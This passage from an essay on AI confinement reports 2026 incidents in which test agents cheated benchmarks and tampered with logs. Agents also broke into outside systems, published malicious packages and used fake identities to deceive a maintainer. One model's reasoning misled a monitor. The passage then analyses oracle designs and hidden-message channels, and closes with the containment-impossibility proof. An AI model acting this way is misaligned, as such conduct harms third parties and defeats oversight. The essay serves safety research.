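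Three outside investigators reached a different conclusion. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents needed only four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the ExploitGym benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring program worked.

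The difference in motive matters for confinement. An agent that wants the answers can stop once it has them, but one that wants to fool its examiner has a reason to study the examiner and falsify the evidence that the people confining it use to find out what happened. Of the transcripts the investigators examined, 7% were spoofed.

The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact their report. In the copy that beSpacific (2026) posted, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

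OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the outside world, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents that can share what they find are much harder to confine. If each of 1,200 agents independently has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and that agent can then use the board to tell the rest. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, but its refusal did not stop the others from attacking Hugging Face.

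### A connection nobody meant to leave open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, where it found three break-ins. It later found a fourth and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, but found no others as serious. Anthropic describes all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). They involved seven runs and four models. About 98% of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so seven in 481 million is not a failure rate.

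The same outside company had built all the exercises. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a target machine as part of a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

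An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could see was real. It wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, broke into several accounts, and stopped as soon as it realised its mistake. That it stopped may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It tried and failed to get money, but it obtained an e-mail address and then an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It uploaded a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database. The any-channel claim requires footholds like an account and other people's credentials, and Mythos 5 got both without persuading anyone.

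In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. By September, it thought it had taken those statements too much at face value. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

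This complicates the premise that an AI must learn enough about its surroundings before it can escape. Mythos 5's extensive general knowledge of software was enough for it to gain a foothold, even while it described its situation wrongly. To stay out, an AI would probably need to understand its situation more accurately, since it would have to know who might shut it down.

This case also involved a kind of persuasion, though not of a human. Anthropic tested whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have flagged the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. Replacing human guards with AI monitors may therefore make persuasion possible again in a system designed to exclude it. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

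Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two later models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so their behavior on the real internet is hard to predict.

### Fake accounts on a permitted connection

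The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had deliberately given its agents internet access, both to test what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have and because the agents needed to download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted an exercise on simulated networks in 122 runs overall, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations.

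Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs. The other five models stayed in bounds in all 44 of their runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who also suspected it opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

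The fake accounts hid that an AI was behind the request, and the maintainer was not a gatekeeper, so this was ordinary deception rather than direct persuasion. It still gives some idea of how an AI that is bad at persuading people might fare once it can contact strangers. Mythos 5 failed because the maintainer could judge the code for himself or herself, regardless of what the accounts said in its favour. Listeners in the persuasion experiments could not test a claim about British policy in the same way. On PyPI, where the same model had no reviewer to convince, its malicious package was published.

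The comparison suggests that unsupervised software may be the easier route out, and that a person with a simple habit of checking can be a better barrier than the role-plays imply. But two events can't establish a rule, and an AI that fails with one maintainer can easily try another project.

The agent's apparent aim was again to finish the exercise. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, and errors in some of the prompts had made it believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks the errors contributed to the behaviour but don't fully explain it, since the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

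AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood who its targets were, and published the findings in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation.

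With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. Adding a further section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

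A keeper who interviews a confined AI about what it would do may therefore learn little about what it will do during a difficult task. These replays were simulations, though, and a model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave differently. The researchers left out results for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, because it recognised the simulation too often.

Models from more than one company have used deception. In a separate set of simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers, and that it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

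AISI says that its July incident was not a sandbox escape, and this is right, because the agents didn't try to break out of their virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. But they did find a way around their separation from each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Keepers who start a fresh copy of an AI for each task can't assume that it has no help from earlier copies if those copies could leave things on the internet.

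### A hardened network with nobody watching

The models in AISI's Zero Energy tests never left the simulation, but the results show how well current models can find a way through a network that people have tried to secure. As Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, the network had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

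| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all twelve attempts. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier networks.

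Progress has been quick. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the new simulation, Zero Energy, to remain unsolved for much longer.

Specialists designed the network and other specialists checked it, but the models still found routes that nobody had intended. This is the best support in these events for Yudkowsky's view that people who can't see a way out are too confident that there isn't one. Keepers who connect a confined AI to an internal network, even one with no link to the internet, should expect it to find unintended routes too.

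But the test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The error makes it harder to know whether the network would have withstood the attack if AISI had configured it as planned.

The lack of defenders may matter more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. It scored 100% on average in simulated network attacks but only 52% on evading detection. Its evasion score was almost the same as that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI laboratory that watches its network closely would therefore force the model to rely on the skill that has improved least. But evasion could also improve quickly, and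 the defenders would have to notice an attack that might be over within hours.

### Were the boxes just badly built?

Ross McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face attack as more of a containment story than an attacker story. He draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic similarly believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models got internet access by accident, while AISI had granted it deliberately. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier that was supposed to hold them.

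These events therefore give the full any-channel claim little support. Every agent could run commands, and most could reach the whole internet. None was limited to sending text to a reader, let alone to answering yes or no. The events do establish, more narrowly, that an AI well below superintelligence can gain a foothold through software alone when its test environment has a network connection and a flaw. The agents that got into outside organisations' systems in two cases did not need persuasion. In AISI's incident, the model resorted to social pressure, which failed.

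OpenAI's isolation failed, the company that built Anthropic's exercises left a connection open, and AISI made mistakes both in its prompts and in the starting access for Zero Energy. All of them work on cybersecurity professionally, so competent engineering is a less reassuring remedy than sceptics might suggest. Even a box that is sound on paper can fail if someone sets it up wrongly, and the more boxes people set up, the more likely such a mistake becomes.

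These cases can't be used to estimate how often confinement fails, because agents that stay confined don't make the news. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so these were not isolated events, but nobody has published a comparable count of tests in which an agent met a properly closed boundary and gave up.

The agents left their test environments to finish a task or get a good score, and none seems to have wanted freedom for its own sake. An AI that wanted to escape would have more reason to plan ahead and hide its progress, so the incidents probably understate what it could do with the same abilities. But the testers had made break-ins more likely by asking these agents to attack something and removing their safeguards. An AI confined to medical research would start with its safeguards in place and no instruction to attack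 anything.

How long the agents went unnoticed is as worrying as how they got out, because a plan to shut an AI down works only if somebody knows it is needed. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of an alert about unusual data transfers, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic discovered the January incident only in August. Neither agent used the time to establish itself anywhere, but that doesn't show what a more capable AI could do with seven months.

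### Will developers use a box at all?

Even a perfect box protects nobody if developers don't keep their AI in it. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that developers won't. They accept that people could bury a computer under a dozen metres of concrete and never go near it, but they argue that nobody would spend a fortune building an AI and then bury it.

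Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning is mostly commercial. An assistant that can read its user's e-mail and use the web is worth more than one that can't, so companies will keep adding connections. This will create far too many interactions for people to monitor. A company that holds back will lose ground to a more reckless competitor, and smaller firms will connect any new model to every tool they can. Developers try to limit the code their AI systems run, but the limits often fail. Yudkowsky and Soares cite research from 2024 that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 software frameworks for building applications on language models.

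This is hard to dispute as a description of how companies sell AI. The 2026 incidents show that people who test whether an AI is safe also have a reason, other than profit, to connect it to the internet. AISI, a public body, opened the connection because a model without internet access might look less dangerous than it is. It says such choices are common practice in testing advanced models.

Organisations can change their minds, however, and do confine AI agents when a failure has embarrassed them and confinement doesn't mean giving up a product. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Anthropic has hardened its own test environments and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards.

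That mainly protects the public during testing. After release, the company will connect the model to customers' systems, so earlier confinement helps only if the tests reveal whatever is wrong. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 displayed. A company could also keep its most dangerous model permanently confined, but it would then have to earn back the cost some other way.

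The commercial argument is about incentives, so someone could accept it and still believe that a well-built box would hold. Better engineering wouldn't change those incentives, but a law that bound every developer might, because a company that confined its AI would no longer lose customers to one that didn't. Anthropic recognizes the same competitive problem and says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such a law would be hard to enforce, especially across borders, and developers would press for the loosest confinement that still let them sell something. The obvious candidate is a machine that gives answers but takes no actions.

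## Machines that may only answer questions

An oracle, a machine that only answers questions, is useless until somebody acts on its answers. Yudkowsky and Soares base their general argument against boxes on this fact. Their argument is the strongest form of the any-channel claim because it does not depend on leaking hardware, a software flaw or a gullible guard.

### The person who carries out the answer

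The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that may talk only to Alice, who wants it to produce technology that no human could invent. It calls such a request "an incredibly rich channel of influence all on its own". Suppose Alice asks for a cancer drug, and a thousand different molecules would work. If one of them would also do something the AI wants several years later, the AI can recommend that one and truthfully tell her that it cures the cancer. Once her tests confirm this, she has the drug manufactured, and the AI has acted on the world through her without making her believe anything false about the cure.

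The argument depends on how hard it is to check a design. Alice can test whether the drug works, but to be safe she also needs to know that it does nothing else. If 3,000 patients take it and none suffers a particular harm, she can be about 95% confident that the harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. She learns very little from a two-year trial about a harm that begins in the third year. With an ordinary drug, she can at least assume that nobody chose the molecule to get it past her trial. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by advanced aliens who have a strong incentive to trick us.

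They conclude that an AI that can't affect the world is safe but useless, and that one that can affect it enough to be useful is unsafe. The first part is plainly true. The second is convincing in Alice's case, because the AI has enormous freedom in what it gives her and she can't fully check the result. But it doesn't follow for every question. A yes or no about where to drill for oil could be worth a fortune, yet the AI has only two answers to choose from. Because an answer can be valuable even when the AI has little freedom in choosing it, several researchers have tried to design oracles that keep much of the value and remove most of the freedom.

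### Why every useful box leaks

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered running an AI in a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a leakproof box was impossible, or at least pointless. People must at least observe the AI to get any use out of it, and observing it lets information out.

Chalmers relied on persuasion to explain how an AI that could let information out could then escape itself. Its creators would presumably have some way to give it more access to our world, and an AI that understood human psychology could work out how to make them use it. Even without a conversation, an AI that had read human texts could behave in ways that would make the people watching it want to release it. Its keepers would therefore have to stop information about people from getting in, but Chalmers expected a superintelligence to find clues in the design of its world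 anyway.

His argument fails if the AI can't persuade anybody, which makes it weaker than the one about Alice. He also thought boxes could be useful in the early stages of AI and were almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

Astronomers would face a similar problem if they received a long message from aliens, as Hippke and Learned argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (2018). People could print a simple black-and-white picture and study it on paper, so any harm would have to come from its meaning. But a compressed message would need instructions for unpacking it, which amount to a program. Unpacking would take billions of steps, too many to do by hand, so people would have to run alien code on a computer. Even a file of equations may contain a virus if it uses TeX, a typesetting system that is also a full programming language.

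Hippke and Learned then imagine that the message contains an AI, which people run in a box on the Moon with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. Accepting seems rational, but it is hard to say where to stop trading. If the cure turns out to be a blueprint for tiny robots that nobody understands, the researchers are in Alice's position. The AI might also offer to save a guard's dying daughter, or win so many admirers that a democratic government would have to release it.

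According to Hippke and Learned, an AI with some chance of escaping in every period will eventually get out, which is true if the chance stays constant but not if it falls fast enough. For example, a 1% risk in the first year that halves every year after adds up to less than 2% over all time. Their main conclusion is also weaker than their title may suggest. They say nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty, but still "strongly encourage" people to read one because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

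Unlike these astronomers, who must accept whatever format the aliens chose, the keepers of an AI can insist on plain text and refuse to run anything the AI writes. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined many such precautions in their 2012 paper on oracles. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists several, including running the oracle in a simulated world, allowing it only yes-or-no answers, and resetting it after each question. A reset stops the oracle from building influence over a user across many conversations, unless it can leave notes for its later copies, as agents did in AISI's 2026 incident.

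A reset does not restrict the content of a single answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world" and could tempt even unselfish people with an end to poverty or disease. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Babcock and colleagues recommend stricter rules for more intelligent systems. Once an untrusted AI passes some level of intelligence, they say, people shouldn't have two-way conversations with it, and past a higher level people should be very careful even with its log files. Pictures are risky too, since the AI could hide messages in them or exploit flaws in the software that displays them. Allowing only a few multiple-choice answers would stop the AI from persuading people to release it, but Babcock and colleagues think this would make it much less useful and much harder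 to study.

### Choosing from a fixed list

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that an oracle earns the highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one of the outputs it could produce would lead to its release. An oracle that can say anything will therefore choose such an output.

A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that its keepers wrote beforehand. If the list has eight answers, the choice carries three bits, because 2³ is 8. A 24,000-bit page of text is one of 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible pages, a number with more than 7,000 digits. Nobody can check all of those in advance, but a careful person can read eight answers and consider what would happen if people followed each one. The most harm the AI can then do with its answer is to pick the worst of eight things its keepers were already willing to do.

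The keepers might ask the oracle which of eight companies' shares will do best over the next week, and set its reward at (8 − *r*)/7, where *r* is the rank of the company it chooses. The oracle would get 1 for choosing the best company, 6/7 for the second best, and 0 for the worst. It must care only about its reward for this one answer. If it also cared about later rewards, it could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together led to its release.

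Using several oracles can create the same problem. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits. Keepers who trust only five-bit messages might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but the two halves can be paired in 1,024 ways, and nobody has checked the pairs. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this only if the keepers can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

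The oracle's answer may also change the outcome. If it predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy the shares and make the prediction come true. A good question therefore has a best answer that stays the same after people hear it. Some outcomes are also hard to judge afterwards. For example, keepers who fund the research project the oracle recommends won't see how the others would have turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does.

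A fixed list can contain only things that people have thought of, so this oracle could choose between cancer drugs but not invent one. The subject of the list also matters. A three-bit answer is enough to choose which of eight people should run the laboratory, and an AI that wanted to escape would have a strong interest in who was chosen.

### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. A random event determines whether the system erases each answer before anyone sees it.

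| | Answer erased | Answer not erased |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees it | Only an automatic judge | The keepers |
| Can it influence people? | No | Yes |
| Reward | A score for accuracy | Zero |
| When the oracle's task ends | After the judge has scored the answer | Before anyone reads the answer |

Suppose the keepers want to know *F*, the price of a share in three months, and the oracle's forecast is *o*. Let *I* be 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

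*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the value they actually expect. One such rule is *S* = −(*F* − *o*)², which penalises the square of the error. If the chance of erasure is *p*, the oracle's expected reward is

*p* × (expected score if erased) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

With the squared-error rule, the oracle's expected score when its answer *o* is erased is −*V* − (*m* − *o*)². Here *m* is the average price the oracle expects if nobody reads its answer, and *V* measures how uncertain that price is. Since nobody reads an erased answer, the choice of *o* can't change *m* or *V*, so the oracle maximizes this expected score by answering *m*.

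This design removes the oracle's motive to influence its keepers. A message could trick them into releasing the oracle only if they read it, and in that case the reward is zero whatever they do. The oracle doesn't know beforehand whether the system will erase its answer, so the keepers get the same honest forecast that the judge would have scored. The chance of erasure, *p*, can be small, because multiplying the expected score by *p* doesn't change which answer is best.

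Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would have predicted 10.5, and the profit would have risen to 10.5. The counterfactual design removes this incentive to influence the outcome, but its forecasts are wrong whenever publishing them changes the result.

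The design works only for questions that a machine can score without anyone reading the answer. Predictions of share prices are easy to score this way. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, and the quality of the answers people do read depends on those tests. A new invention is much harder, because its blueprint exists only in the erased answer. An automatic system would have to build and test the invention, which would give the AI a way to act on the physical world.

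The judge must also be tamper-proof, since the oracle could otherwise earn a high score by writing an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge's software. For similar reasons, the oracle must be unable to influence the random event that triggers erasure. After an erasure, the keepers must not ask a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle expects them to, its forecast may describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

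The counterfactual design depends most of all on the AI caring only about this reward. If training gave the AI some other goal, the design would not protect anyone, because people read most of the AI's answers, which can be any length. A fixed list would still limit such an AI to the answers on it, so keepers who aren't sure what their AI wants have a good reason to prefer the list, even though it is less useful.

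### Locking the operator in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a locked room to remove the same motive. The human operator sits inside with the computer, and the room blocks every known way for information to get out. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and all remaining steps get a reward of 0.

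The AI acts only to maximise its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the world outside its room until the operator leaves, and by then that reward is fixed, so gaining power outside the room would not increase it. Both the room and the restriction to the current episode's reward are necessary. An AI that also maximised reward in later episodes could use the operator to influence the outside world, and one that maximised only the current episode's reward but had an internet connection could seize control of that reward before the episode ended.

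The AI also has to learn that its rewards work this way, and it might learn something slightly different. For example, it might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something after they leave that would change the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the AI's experience equally well.

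Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to *β* to the power *ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, a model that needs 100 extra cells starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight. A dangerous model, in which events outside the room affect the current reward, has to keep track of those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory than the true model.

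They assume this rather than prove it, but offer some evidence. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those that handled larger environments used more memory. Given the assumption, they prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

The proof holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues expect the AI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they argue for it only informally. Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. The design is mainly valuable for showing that an AI could be generally intelligent without seeking power outside its box.

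Even if the design worked perfectly, it would reward the AI for convincing the operator rather than for being right. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people would learn from a faulty solution and could ask the AI in later episodes for the best argument against its next proposal. But this assumes that a faulty solution does little damage. The AI has no reason either to hide a harmful feature in a design or to leave one out. An operator who walks out with the blueprint for a new virus is in much the same position as Alice.

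The AI might also threaten to harm the outside world unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving. That is true, but an operator who does nothing also gets no benefit from the AI's answer, so the operator must still choose between safety and usefulness.

### Answers that a machine can check

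Alice couldn't check what she received. A mathematical proof is much easier to check than to find if the AI writes it in a formal language. Sarma and Hay suggest working towards safer oracles by starting with ones that only do mathematics and connecting them to theorem provers, programs that can verify every step of a proof from the axioms. Ordinary computer algebra systems, which solve equations, don't offer the same assurance, and a larger AI might exploit their flaws to mislead a user.

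Recent results show how valuable checked proofs can be. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with proofs in Lean, a theorem prover. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about infinite groups, and a theorem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once. Henry Yuen, who had spent a couple of years on the quantum problem in graduate school, wrote of the problems in this release, "I feel their importance in my bones" (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen, 2026).

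Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each one, so nobody has to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but this is far less work than checking the proofs by hand. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader of the August release has to check twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

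But OpenAI published the proofs themselves, and a valid proof can still contain a hidden message. An AI that can arrange 20 independent steps in any order has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, enough to encode 61 bits, or seven characters of text. It can encode much more by varying the names it uses or adding unnecessary steps. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* therefore recommends asking for answers that are unique as well as verifiable. If a problem has several solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give.

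In the safest version, the keepers choose a theorem, the AI submits a proof to the checker, and people learn only whether the proof passed. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* adds that the timing must be fixed, because the AI could otherwise send information through how long it takes to answer. The checker might, for example, accept proofs for ten minutes and always report exactly when the time is up. The keepers then receive a single bit, and the AI can't make it a "yes" unless it has found a proof. The drawback is that they learn that the theorem is true but not why.

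*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a way to recover the proof as well. The keepers ask one AI whether it can find a proof that is one bit long, then ask a fresh AI about two bits, and so on until the answer is yes. Next they ask whether there is a proof of that length that begins with 0, and continue bit by bit until they have the whole proof. They destroy any AI that fails to produce a proof, so each one has a strong reason to succeed if it can. The procedure should end with the shortest proof, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short, so the AIs cannot choose which proof to give. A proof of a million bits takes about two million questions. A cleverer method needs only about 80 questions to recover a proof of a trillion bits, but it ends by releasing the whole proof in one message.

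However, if enough of the AIs pretended not to find the shorter proofs, the search would end at a longer one with room for a hidden message. They wouldn't need to communicate, because each could work out what the others were likely to do. Whether they would accept destruction for this depends on what they want, and readers of the essay disagreed about that. Its author eventually added that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The bandwidth is also much larger than it seems, since two million yes-or-no answers carry up to two million bits, as much as about 80 pages of text.

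A single verdict on a theorem that people chose themselves avoids these problems. It is probably about as safe as a useful answer from a superintelligence can be, provided that the checker is sound and nothing else leaks. But a true theorem can still be dangerous. For example, a proof that some method breaks a widely used code would help thieves, and SiliconANGLE notes that one of the August results bears on lattice cryptography. The keepers must also control the questions, because letting the AI suggest theorems to prove would give it back much of the freedom that the checker took away.

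### Would a safe oracle be enough?

In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky raises a different objection to restricted uses like these. He argues that building an AI that is safe because it can do very little doesn't stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He thinks the first developers of advanced AI must use it to do something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. He doesn't advocate this, but considers it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He thinks any AI that could act on this scale would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone, and that nobody has found a use for a weaker AI that would be enough.

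The mathematical results of 2026 fit his argument, since none of them has prevented anyone from building dangerous AI. Proofs might help people make AI safe, but much of the difficulty is working out what to prove. An oracle that chose among cancer drugs could save many lives and still do nothing about a reckless competitor.

This objection is about whether a confined AI could protect the world from other AIs. It doesn't show that the AI could escape. Someone could accept all of it and still believe that an oracle limited to three-bit answers would stay in its box. Yudkowsky's sponge argument doesn't require every restricted use to be unsafe, so it doesn't support the claim that any channel is enough for escape.

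It also assumes that the AI itself must stop the competitors. If governments stopped them by law, an oracle would only have to be useful enough to justify its cost. Yudkowsky replies that even if all the powerful developers held back, the danger would only be delayed, because weaker ones would catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. That may be right, but people could make better use of the delay with a reasonably safe oracle to consult.

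## Attempts to prove that confinement must fail or can hold

A mathematical proof might settle whether any box can hold a superintelligence, whereas examining boxes one at a time could go on forever without an answer. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible, using computability theory, the study of which problems a program can solve at all. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro think proofs can instead help people keep even a superintelligence under control.

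### From the halting problem to containment

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Many individual cases are easy, but no single method always finishes with the right answer.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as a computer with a program *R*, which receives the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. They divide containment between two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* will harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(*R*, *D*) consults Harm, blocks *R* if the answer is TRUE, and lets it run if the answer is FALSE. So Control works only if Harm always gives the right answer in a finite time. They prove that it can't:

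1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where *T* can't hurt anyone. If *T* finishes, HaltHarm then runs HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.
2. If *T* halts, HaltHarm goes on to harm people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts.
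3. Suppose someone has written a perfect Harm. Given HaltHarm with the input (*T*, *I*), it returns TRUE if *T* halts on *I*, and FALSE if it doesn't.
4. Since *T* and *I* can be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so a perfect Harm doesn't exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that *R* can simulate any program, that *D* can include any input, and that *R* has at least one operation that harms humans. A perfect Control requires a perfect Harm, so they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

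The reasoning about Harm is valid, but its core is not new. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces it to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can tell which are which. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by the same theorem, no general method can tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

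### What the theorem leaves open

Keepers need to judge only the program they want to run, not every possible program. CSER compares this to mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable, and engineers have proved much more complicated programs correct.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny abstract computers that start with a blank tape, write as many symbols as a machine of their size can, and then stop. No general method can recognise one, but people can still solve particular cases. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases. It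 produced a computer-checked proof that a machine found in 1989, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver.

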